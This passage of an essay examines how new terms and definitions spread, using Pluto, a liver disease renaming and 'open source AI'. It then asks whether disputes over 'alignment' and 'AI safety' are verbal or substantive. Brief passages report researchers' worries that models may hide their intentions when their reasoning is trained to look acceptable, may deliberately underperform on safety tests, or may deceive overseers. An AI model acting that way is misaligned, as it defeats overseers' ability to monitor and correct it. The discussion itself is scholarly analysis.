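The public has been slower. Landes and Reuter estimate from the answers of people who had read no explanation that between 60 and 80 per cent of the British and American users of their survey site still thought of Pluto as a planet in December 2022. In November 2024, 49 per cent agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, 31 per cent disagreed and 20 per cent didn't know. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't show a trend. The word "technically" may also have raised agreement, because someone can agree with the statement and still call Pluto a planet in conversation.

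The conditions for this change were about as good as anyone could hope for. It was easy to explain, newspapers and schools spread it, and hardly anyone had money at stake. After 16 to 18 years, about half the public had adopted it.

### Renaming a liver disease

Doctors had more practical reasons for wanting to rename "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease" (NAFLD), a build-up of fat in the liver not caused by heavy drinking. The name defined the disease by what it was not, and many people thought that "fatty" shamed patients. An earlier proposal, MAFLD, kept the word "fatty" and came from a group of experts without the backing of the main liver societies. In 2023, the American, European and Latin American societies led a second attempt. As AAFP's *New Year, New Name* reports, more than 200 experts agreed on "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease" (MASLD). The new name replaces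 "fatty" with "steatotic", which means the same thing but which few patients will hear as an insult.

The experts who renamed NAFLD as MASLD also changed its definition. *NAFLD vs MASLD (Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease)* (Gastaldelli, 2025) reports that they used a Delphi process, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and sees the group's answers between rounds. A diagnosis now requires at least one of five risk factors linked to heart disease and metabolism. A separate category, MetALD, covers patients who also drink moderately heavily, which for women means 140 to 350 grams of alcohol a week, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site.

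The societies didn't expect a vote to be enough. MDedge's *The new word in liver disease* describes how the American society began talks with the Food and Drug Administration, patients' groups and drug companies to find out what might stop them from using the new name. Three months after the change, the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena was doubtful, arguing that companies had little reason to pay for new marketing campaigns and that the change would depend on regulators and scientific journals adopting the name first.

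By 2025, researchers were using "MASLD" in paper titles and applying it to studies from before the change. This shows that the name had caught on in research, but not how many doctors use it with patients. A review that year by Iruzubieta, Jimenez-Gonzalez and colleagues listed remaining difficulties, including confusion during the changeover, linguistic and cultural problems, and adding the term to the international systems hospitals use to code diseases.

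### "Open source" without an enforcer

A third case is closer to the AI terms because companies wanted to keep using the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the best-known definition of open source software since the late 1990s. In October 2024, it published a definition of open source AI. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the developer to release the model's weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

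A few research groups had already released models that met this standard. Meta advertised its Llama models as open source, but they didn't meet it, because the licence restricted how people could use them and Meta published little about its training data. Meta said it disagreed with the definition and that there was no single definition of open source AI, and it kept using the term. Some campaigners thought the OSI had been too lenient because it didn't require developers to release the training data itself.

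The OSI had a good reputation, a clear definition and years of experience, but it could not make a company stop using the phrase "open source". The phrase also expresses approval, especially among programmers, so a company that gave it up would lose something. One prominent refusal doesn't show how companies usually behave, but it suggests that a respected body may not be able to control an attractive label if it can't penalise people who ignore its definition.

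### The conditions compared

| Term | Who had authority | Did rivals use the word? | What refusal cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish spellings** | A national academy | Hardly, apart from reprints of old books | Probably correction by teachers and editors | Fast and nearly complete |
| **American spellings** | Dictionaries, by advice only | Yes, people who kept British spellings | Little | Gradual, over many decades |
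| **"Planet"** | An international assembly of astronomers | A few astronomers | Some friction within the profession, nothing for the public | Most astronomers, about half the public |
| **Fatty liver disease** | The main liver societies | Companies used the old name | More as journals and regulators switch | Established in research, unfinished elsewhere |
| **"Open source AI"** | The OSI, by reputation only | Yes, including Meta | Criticism | A clear definition that a major company rejected |
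| **"AI safety"** | Nobody for the general term | Yes, from extinction researchers to politicians | Nothing | Several meanings |
| **"Alignment"** | Nobody, though MIRI and Russell had influence early on | Yes, including the makers of chat models | Nothing | The word spread without an agreed meaning |
| **"Intent alignment"** | Christiano, as its inventor | A few specialists, with other definitions | Some confusion in a small community | In use among specialists, usually close to his sense |

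Authority seems to matter most where somebody can make it inconvenient to refuse a new name or definition. An author who ignores a disease's new name may have to argue with a journal, and a developer that ignores a statutory definition may have to pay a fine, but a company that uses "aligned" loosely faces no such penalty. Competing interests also matter. Nobody had a commercial interest in *quando*, whereas AI companies can gain customers by calling their models safe or aligned.

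"AI safety" and "alignment" are therefore most like "open source AI", but in a weaker position because they have no equivalent of the OSI. "Intent alignment" is more like a new technical name. It had almost no earlier users to persuade, and companies gain less from using it, since a customer is unlikely to choose a chatbot because it is intent-aligned. These differences help explain its modest success. This comparison rests on a handful of remembered cases rather than a sample of all attempts, and many failed proposals have probably left no trace.

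### What carries over to AI

The laboratory results apply better to choosing a new name than to redefining an old one. Centola's participants chose between two names for the same face and could see at once when their names didn't match. AI researchers already share a word that has several possible meanings, so two of them can both say that a model is aligned without noticing that they mean different things. They don't face the immediate penalty that made the participants coordinate.

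The players also didn't care which name won. A researcher may care a great deal whether "AI safety" includes extinction, and a company may prefer the vaguer sense. Centola and colleagues calculated that a mild attachment to the old name would only slightly increase the size of the minority needed to change it, but they didn't test people whose jobs or funding depended on the outcome. The experiments still help explain why "notkilleveryoneism" didn't spread further. Its supporters were committed, but they were surely far fewer than a quarter of the people who talk about AI risk, and everyone else could understand one another without the word.

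The astronomy case is most useful as a warning about public uptake. If a nearly uncontested definition of "planet" reached only about half the public, a contested definition of "aligned" would probably do worse. Medicine is a better precedent for changing a term within a profession, because doctors had several societies, a disputed term and companies with reasons to delay. They got the societies to agree on the change before asking regulators and journals to follow. AI researchers have no societies with that standing, and the people who would have to sit on a panel to define "aligned" disagree about what the word is for.

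Research communities have conferences and journals, whose organisers could ask authors to state which sense of "aligned" they are using. This would make some of the mismatches visible, as they automatically were to Centola's players in every round, but it would not settle which sense to use.

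## Whether a new definition settles a dispute or moves it to another word

If every researcher said which sense of "aligned" she was using, some arguments about alignment would end and others would continue under different names. The arguments that ended would have been verbal disputes, like one William James described. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. The argument ends once people accept this distinction.

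### Banning the word

Asking people what they mean is often a poor way to tell whether an argument is verbal, because most people can't define their own words well. Cappelen borrows a test from Chalmers that doesn't depend on definitions. *Verbal Disputes* gives the full version, a three-step procedure that Chalmers calls the method of elimination.

1. The people who are arguing stop using the disputed word and its synonyms.
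2. In the words they have left, they look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original argument.
3. If they find one, the argument wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they don't, it probably was.

A new sentence is roughly part of the old argument if agreeing about the sentence would lead reasonable people to settle the argument. If the new sentence contains another unclear word, the people arguing can ban that word too.

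Suppose two philosophers disagree about the sentence "People could have free will even if earlier causes determined everything they did." If they stop using the words "free will", they may find that they still disagree about whether people in such a world would be morally responsible for their actions, which makes their dispute substantive. Another pair arguing over the same sentence might agree about exactly how much responsibility people would have and find nothing else to argue about, in which case their dispute was only verbal.

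When the two sides have already offered rival definitions, Chalmers suggests numbering them. "Freedom₁" could be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. The two sides can then ask which kind of freedom is required for moral responsibility. The test can fail when a word is so basic that people can't state their disagreement without it, as might happen with "good" in a language that had no other moral terms. "Aligned" isn't that basic, since people explained what they wanted from AI systems long before they used the word.

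Eliezer Yudkowsky gives similar advice, which he calls making a word "taboo", after a party game in which players have to describe something without naming it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a deserted forest. One means that it makes the air vibrate and the other means that nobody hears it, so they agree about what happens. He also points out that avoiding a word can reveal a disagreement. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether there would be artificial intelligence in thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected without that phrase, they might turn out to expect very different things.

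Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one. An online discussion of "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment" shows why. One participant listed four things people might want from an AI system: that it tries to do what a person wants, that it succeeds, that it tries to pursue the person's true goals, or that it achieves those goals. The participant took "outcome alignment" to mean achieving the person's true goals, while someone else used it to mean succeeding at what the person wants. The new phrase distinguished trying from succeeding, but it left open whether "what a person wants" meant her instructions or her deeper goals.

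### Arguing about how to use a word

Some disagreements that survive a ban don't count under the test. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may still disagree, without the word "planet", about whether astronomers should respect tradition or use their terms in the way most useful to science. Chalmers excludes this second disagreement because it affects the argument about Pluto only through a decision about how to use the word. But he doesn't think decisions about words are always trivial. Courts have to decide what counts as murder, and people's attitude to an act can change a great deal if they come to call it "torture" or "terrorism".

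Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that many apparently factual arguments are really about how people ought to use a word. They call this "metalinguistic negotiation". In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each is right by their own standard. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone agrees that a dish is "spicy", so Oscar and Callie are each using the word to try to influence how much spice goes in.

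Their more serious example is a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a definition once used by the US Justice Department, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Each may be saying something true in his own sense of the word. Pointing this out doesn't end the argument, because they still disagree about which definition people should use when deciding how to treat prisoners.

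Herman Cappelen objects that people in these arguments don't care mainly about words, and wouldn't accept a decision about a word as settling the matter. Plunkett and Sundell reply in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* by distinguishing the disagreement people immediately express from their other disagreements. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. In the same way, people can argue over a word while caring much more about something else.

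*Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021), also by Plunkett and Sundell, accepts that many speakers would strongly deny that their debate was about language. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* argues that this is an unacceptable consequence of the theory, because it implies that competent speakers often don't know what they are saying. It holds that people can negotiate about a word only if they know that they mean different things by it. This is a good reason to doubt that such negotiations happen everywhere, but many arguments about AI terms meet the condition. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, for example, knew that they used "alignment" differently and said so. Two people who use the word differently at a meeting without noticing have misunderstood each other and aren't negotiating.

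Marques (2017) makes a different criticism in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, mainly about words for taste and beauty. She imagines an art critic who has always refused to praise a painter and calls her work beautiful only after she seduces him. His reason for using the word has nothing to do with her work. People can therefore negotiate about "beautiful" without disagreeing about beauty. To help sell its model, a company could similarly argue for a definition of "aligned" that the model already meets. Other people might have good reasons to oppose the definition, but the company's reason would have no bearing on whether the model deserved trust.

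### Is fine-tuning a chatbot "alignment"?

Suppose a developer says her team did alignment work when it trained a chatbot to follow instructions and stop insulting people. A researcher who worries about an AI takeover says this isn't alignment. If they stop using the word, they can probably agree that the chatbot now follows instructions more often, that its users prefer it, and that nobody has shown what a far more capable system would do after similar training. Some people in their position would then have nothing left to argue about, and their dispute would have been only about the word.

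Other pairs would find that they disagree about whether the same training would work on a system able to deceive its trainers. The researcher may even think that some of this training does harm. For example, Jha and colleagues mention training a model so that its written reasoning doesn't offend users or look undesirable. They cite a warning from OpenAI researchers that a model may then learn to hide its intentions while its unwanted behaviour continues. This disagreement is about how AI systems work, so experiments can help to resolve it. If the developer could convince the researcher that the method would still work on stronger systems, the researcher might well agree to call it alignment.

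She might also refuse because she thinks the word belongs to the effort to prevent a takeover, not to improving a product. In that case, the dispute about the label is at least partly a negotiation. The label would matter, for example, if a company had promised to use a tenth of its computing power for alignment and then used that whole share to make its chatbot more polite. Chalmers illustrates this problem with a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. They can't set aside the question of what counts as an argument, because the answer determines whether he got what he paid for.

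### Is research on bias "AI safety"?

If two researchers stop using the term "AI safety", they can easily agree that hiring software sometimes discriminates, that research can make this less common, and that such research is worth doing. They may still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much money should go to preventing one.

These remaining disagreements are important, but they are separate from the dispute about the word. Two people could agree about budgets and still disagree about whether research on bias is safety research. Someone could adopt NIST's scheme, which separates fairness from safety, and still think that fairness deserves more money. Someone else could accept the Safety Conception, which counts research on bias as safety research, and give that research very little funding.

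Labels affect funding because institutions use them to make decisions. If a foundation has a programme called "AI safety", its staff will use the term to sort applications, and a researcher who studies bias may be ineligible whatever the merits of her project. Like the cooks, she and her critics then argue about a word because the label has consequences. The foundation could remove that reason for arguing by saying exactly what it wants to fund, such as projects that reduce the chance of human extinction. She might still disagree with the foundation's priorities, but she could say so directly instead of arguing that bias is a kind of danger.

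### Does a narrow definition make the other problems seem less urgent?

Dai complained that Christiano's narrow definition moved some problems Dai thought urgent out of "AI alignment" and into competence, and implied that they were a lower priority. These included helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by AI systems. He thought that even a system with good intentions could damage people's values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgement could develop, invent pleasures that were harder to resist than video games, or sincerely offer them moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

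If the people in this dispute stop using the word "alignment", they no longer need to settle who used it first, and any apparent disagreement about whether these problems are a matter of what a system is trying to do also disappears. They still disagree about how urgent the problems are, and they can argue about that without the word. Rohin Shah defended Christiano's priorities by arguing that a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. Dai agreed that seeing this would be easy but thought that actually helping would be much harder. He also asked how the system could tell which actions were drastic before anyone knew what people valued, since an action that seems harmless under one set of values may be a disaster under another. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation but thought it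 was a more distant problem.

The implication that the other problems matter less is harder to remove. Christiano agreed that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research without saying so. He also withdrew his earlier remark that he liked the broad definition less because it included problems he considered much less urgent. He said he wanted to separate the problem of motives from the others so that people could compare them, and he didn't think motives obviously came first. But he accepted that choosing the term's definition was "a bit loaded" because people already used the term so widely. Shah said he would support making the distinction without the implication, though he suspected that this was now quite hard to do.

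The implication persisted even though everyone in the exchange disowned it, because "alignment" also named the whole field's problem. The later switch to "intent alignment" helped by letting people describe Dai's problems as other kinds of alignment, but they still had to argue about which kind deserved the most work.

### When progress in one sense is a setback in another

The conflict that Jha and colleagues find between the three main senses of "alignment" comes partly from different fears. Some people fear harm from systems that aren't competent enough, such as a chatbot that repeats false medical claims, while others fear harm from very competent systems that pursue the wrong goals. Reducing hallucinations can therefore look like progress to the first group and a danger to the second.

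They also distinguish positive alignment (having the properties people want) from negative alignment (lacking the properties people don't want). Logically, the two are equivalent, since a system that does only what its developers want does nothing they don't want. In practice, developers can test whether a model does well on a fixed task, but they can't list every way it might go wrong. A model can therefore improve at the task and get worse in some way the test doesn't cover. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on one of the company's own tests.

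The table gives the main cases that Jha and colleagues discuss. The possible drawbacks are their predictions or other researchers' worries, and they haven't measured how often these drawbacks occur.

| Change | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce hallucinations** | More accurate answers and less misinformation | A system better able to deceive its overseers |
| **Train a model's written reasoning to look unobjectionable** | Users see nothing offensive | A model that hides its intentions |
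| **Make a chatbot contradict users' false beliefs** | Less flattery, and less encouragement of delusions | More power for developers over what people believe |
| **Make a recommendation system maximise clicks** | It meets its designers' target | Addiction and political polarisation |
| **Filter the training data** | Fewer social harms and less risk of takeover | Small, in their view |

People who share an aim can still disagree about whether chatbots should contradict their users. Some researchers worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over their own societies without any sudden takeover. One of these researchers might want chatbots to correct users more often, so that users don't retreat into their own false beliefs. Another might oppose this because it would give a few companies too much influence over everyone's opinions.

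Separate labels would make such choices clearer but wouldn't settle them. If researchers replaced "alignment" with "task reliability", "social benefit" and "takeover avoidance", they might all agree that a new training method improved the first two and probably made the third slightly worse. They would still have to decide whether to use it, and those who most fear a takeover would disagree with those who don't expect one.

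### Objections to the trade-off argument

Jha and colleagues reject the idea that a single concept of alignment could include all these concerns, arguing that no single ideal can unify them if a change helps one and sets back another. But a single aim can involve such trade-offs. A heavier car may protect its passengers better and be more dangerous to pedestrians, but both effects are matters of road safety. Similarly, someone who thinks AI safety is about reducing every kind of harm from AI can treat the risks of more accurate models as a trade-off within that aim. She still has to weigh the same benefits against the same risks as people who use three words, so Jha and colleagues are right that the conflict over priorities is real.

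They also reject the idea that these disagreements are only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so they conclude that researchers who give it a low priority must find it implausible. But some of these researchers might think a takeover is possible and that nobody can do much about it yet, or that people whom AI already harms have a stronger claim to help. Still, disagreement about how likely a takeover is seems to explain much of the dispute, and no one can work out that likelihood from a definition.

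A milder objection is that the different aims seldom conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several aims at once, and give outside testing of models as a promising example. But they warn that a regulator worried about racial bias could end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. This is a good reason to use more precise words when ordering an audit, but it doesn't show that the aims conflict, since the regulator could order both audits if she had the money. Answering the objection would require evidence about how often the aims conflict, and Jha and colleagues propose two experiments that would provide some. One would measure how often reducing hallucinations improves the abilities a model would need to deceive people. The other would test whether models with greater situational awareness are better at deliberately doing badly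 on safety tests.

### What researchers should do differently

Most of the same paper's recommendations aim to keep the senses apart. Jha and colleagues want authors who write about alignment to say what they are trying to align and how they measure success. They suggest narrower terms for research on today's models, such as "preference alignment", which a system has if it has something like preferences that are desirable by some stated standard. A sceptic could then ask whether the model really has preferences without arguing about takeover, and someone worried about takeover could ask whether the results apply to future systems.

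They also want researchers to be open about differences in method. Predicting how a product will affect society requires some speculation, as does the work on takeover that critics often dismiss as speculative. They think researchers should distinguish large political aims, such as preventing disempowerment, from properties of models that an experiment can test, and should explain the different senses of "alignment" to officials. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for "appropriate" technical tools to evaluate models, but it doesn't distinguish the methods an auditor would need to find demographic bias from those needed to test whether a model can copy itself.

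Their most controversial proposal is that major conferences should sort alignment papers into different areas, each with its own reviewers. They propose this cautiously because they don't want the three senses to become official categories. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, want to bring the different kinds of research together. A conference could satisfy both by having separate tracks, but it would still have to decide who reviews the papers. If only people who worry about takeover review papers on it, they may never have to defend their basic assumptions, but reviewers who consider the whole subject nonsense may reject good work. The organisers would face this choice even if they adopted clear definitions.

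### Where separate senses help

Separating senses probably helps most when people don't realize they disagree. A company, a regulator and a campaign group might all say they want aligned AI, and each might think the others agree. If they had to say what they wanted without using the word, the company might ask for a product that follows instructions, the regulator for one that refuses to help with crime, and the campaign group for one that doesn't put people out of work. They would discover their disagreement and could start to deal with it before signing an agreement that each would interpret differently. Dai saw the same risk among researchers. If somebody says that AI alignment is the most urgent problem, a listener who uses the other definition may agree or disagree with a claim the speaker never made.

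Naming the specific behaviour that was tested makes measurements easier to share. A report that a model refused 95 per cent of requests to write a telephone scam is useful to a developer, a campaigner and a researcher who fears takeover, even if they think it matters for different reasons. If the report said only that the model was "95 per cent aligned", each might think the figure measured something different.

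A new definition does much less to settle who gets money or authority. A foundation that separates five kinds of safety research still has to divide its budget among them. A minister who wants one panel to advise her on AI may avoid choosing the wrong people if she replaces "AI safety expert" with a precise description of the knowledge she needs. But if she needs advice on discrimination, cyberattacks and loss of control, she still has to decide how many seats each subject gets and whose advice to follow when the members disagree.

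Chalmers's numbering is harder to apply to a whole field. In a philosophical argument, both sides give up the original word and use "freedom₁" and "freedom₂" instead, but "alignment" is already in the names of teams, websites and research programmes. Usually one group keeps the plain word, and the others have to add a qualifier such as "intent" or "preference". Two groups could then agree on every definition and still argue about which should use the longer name.
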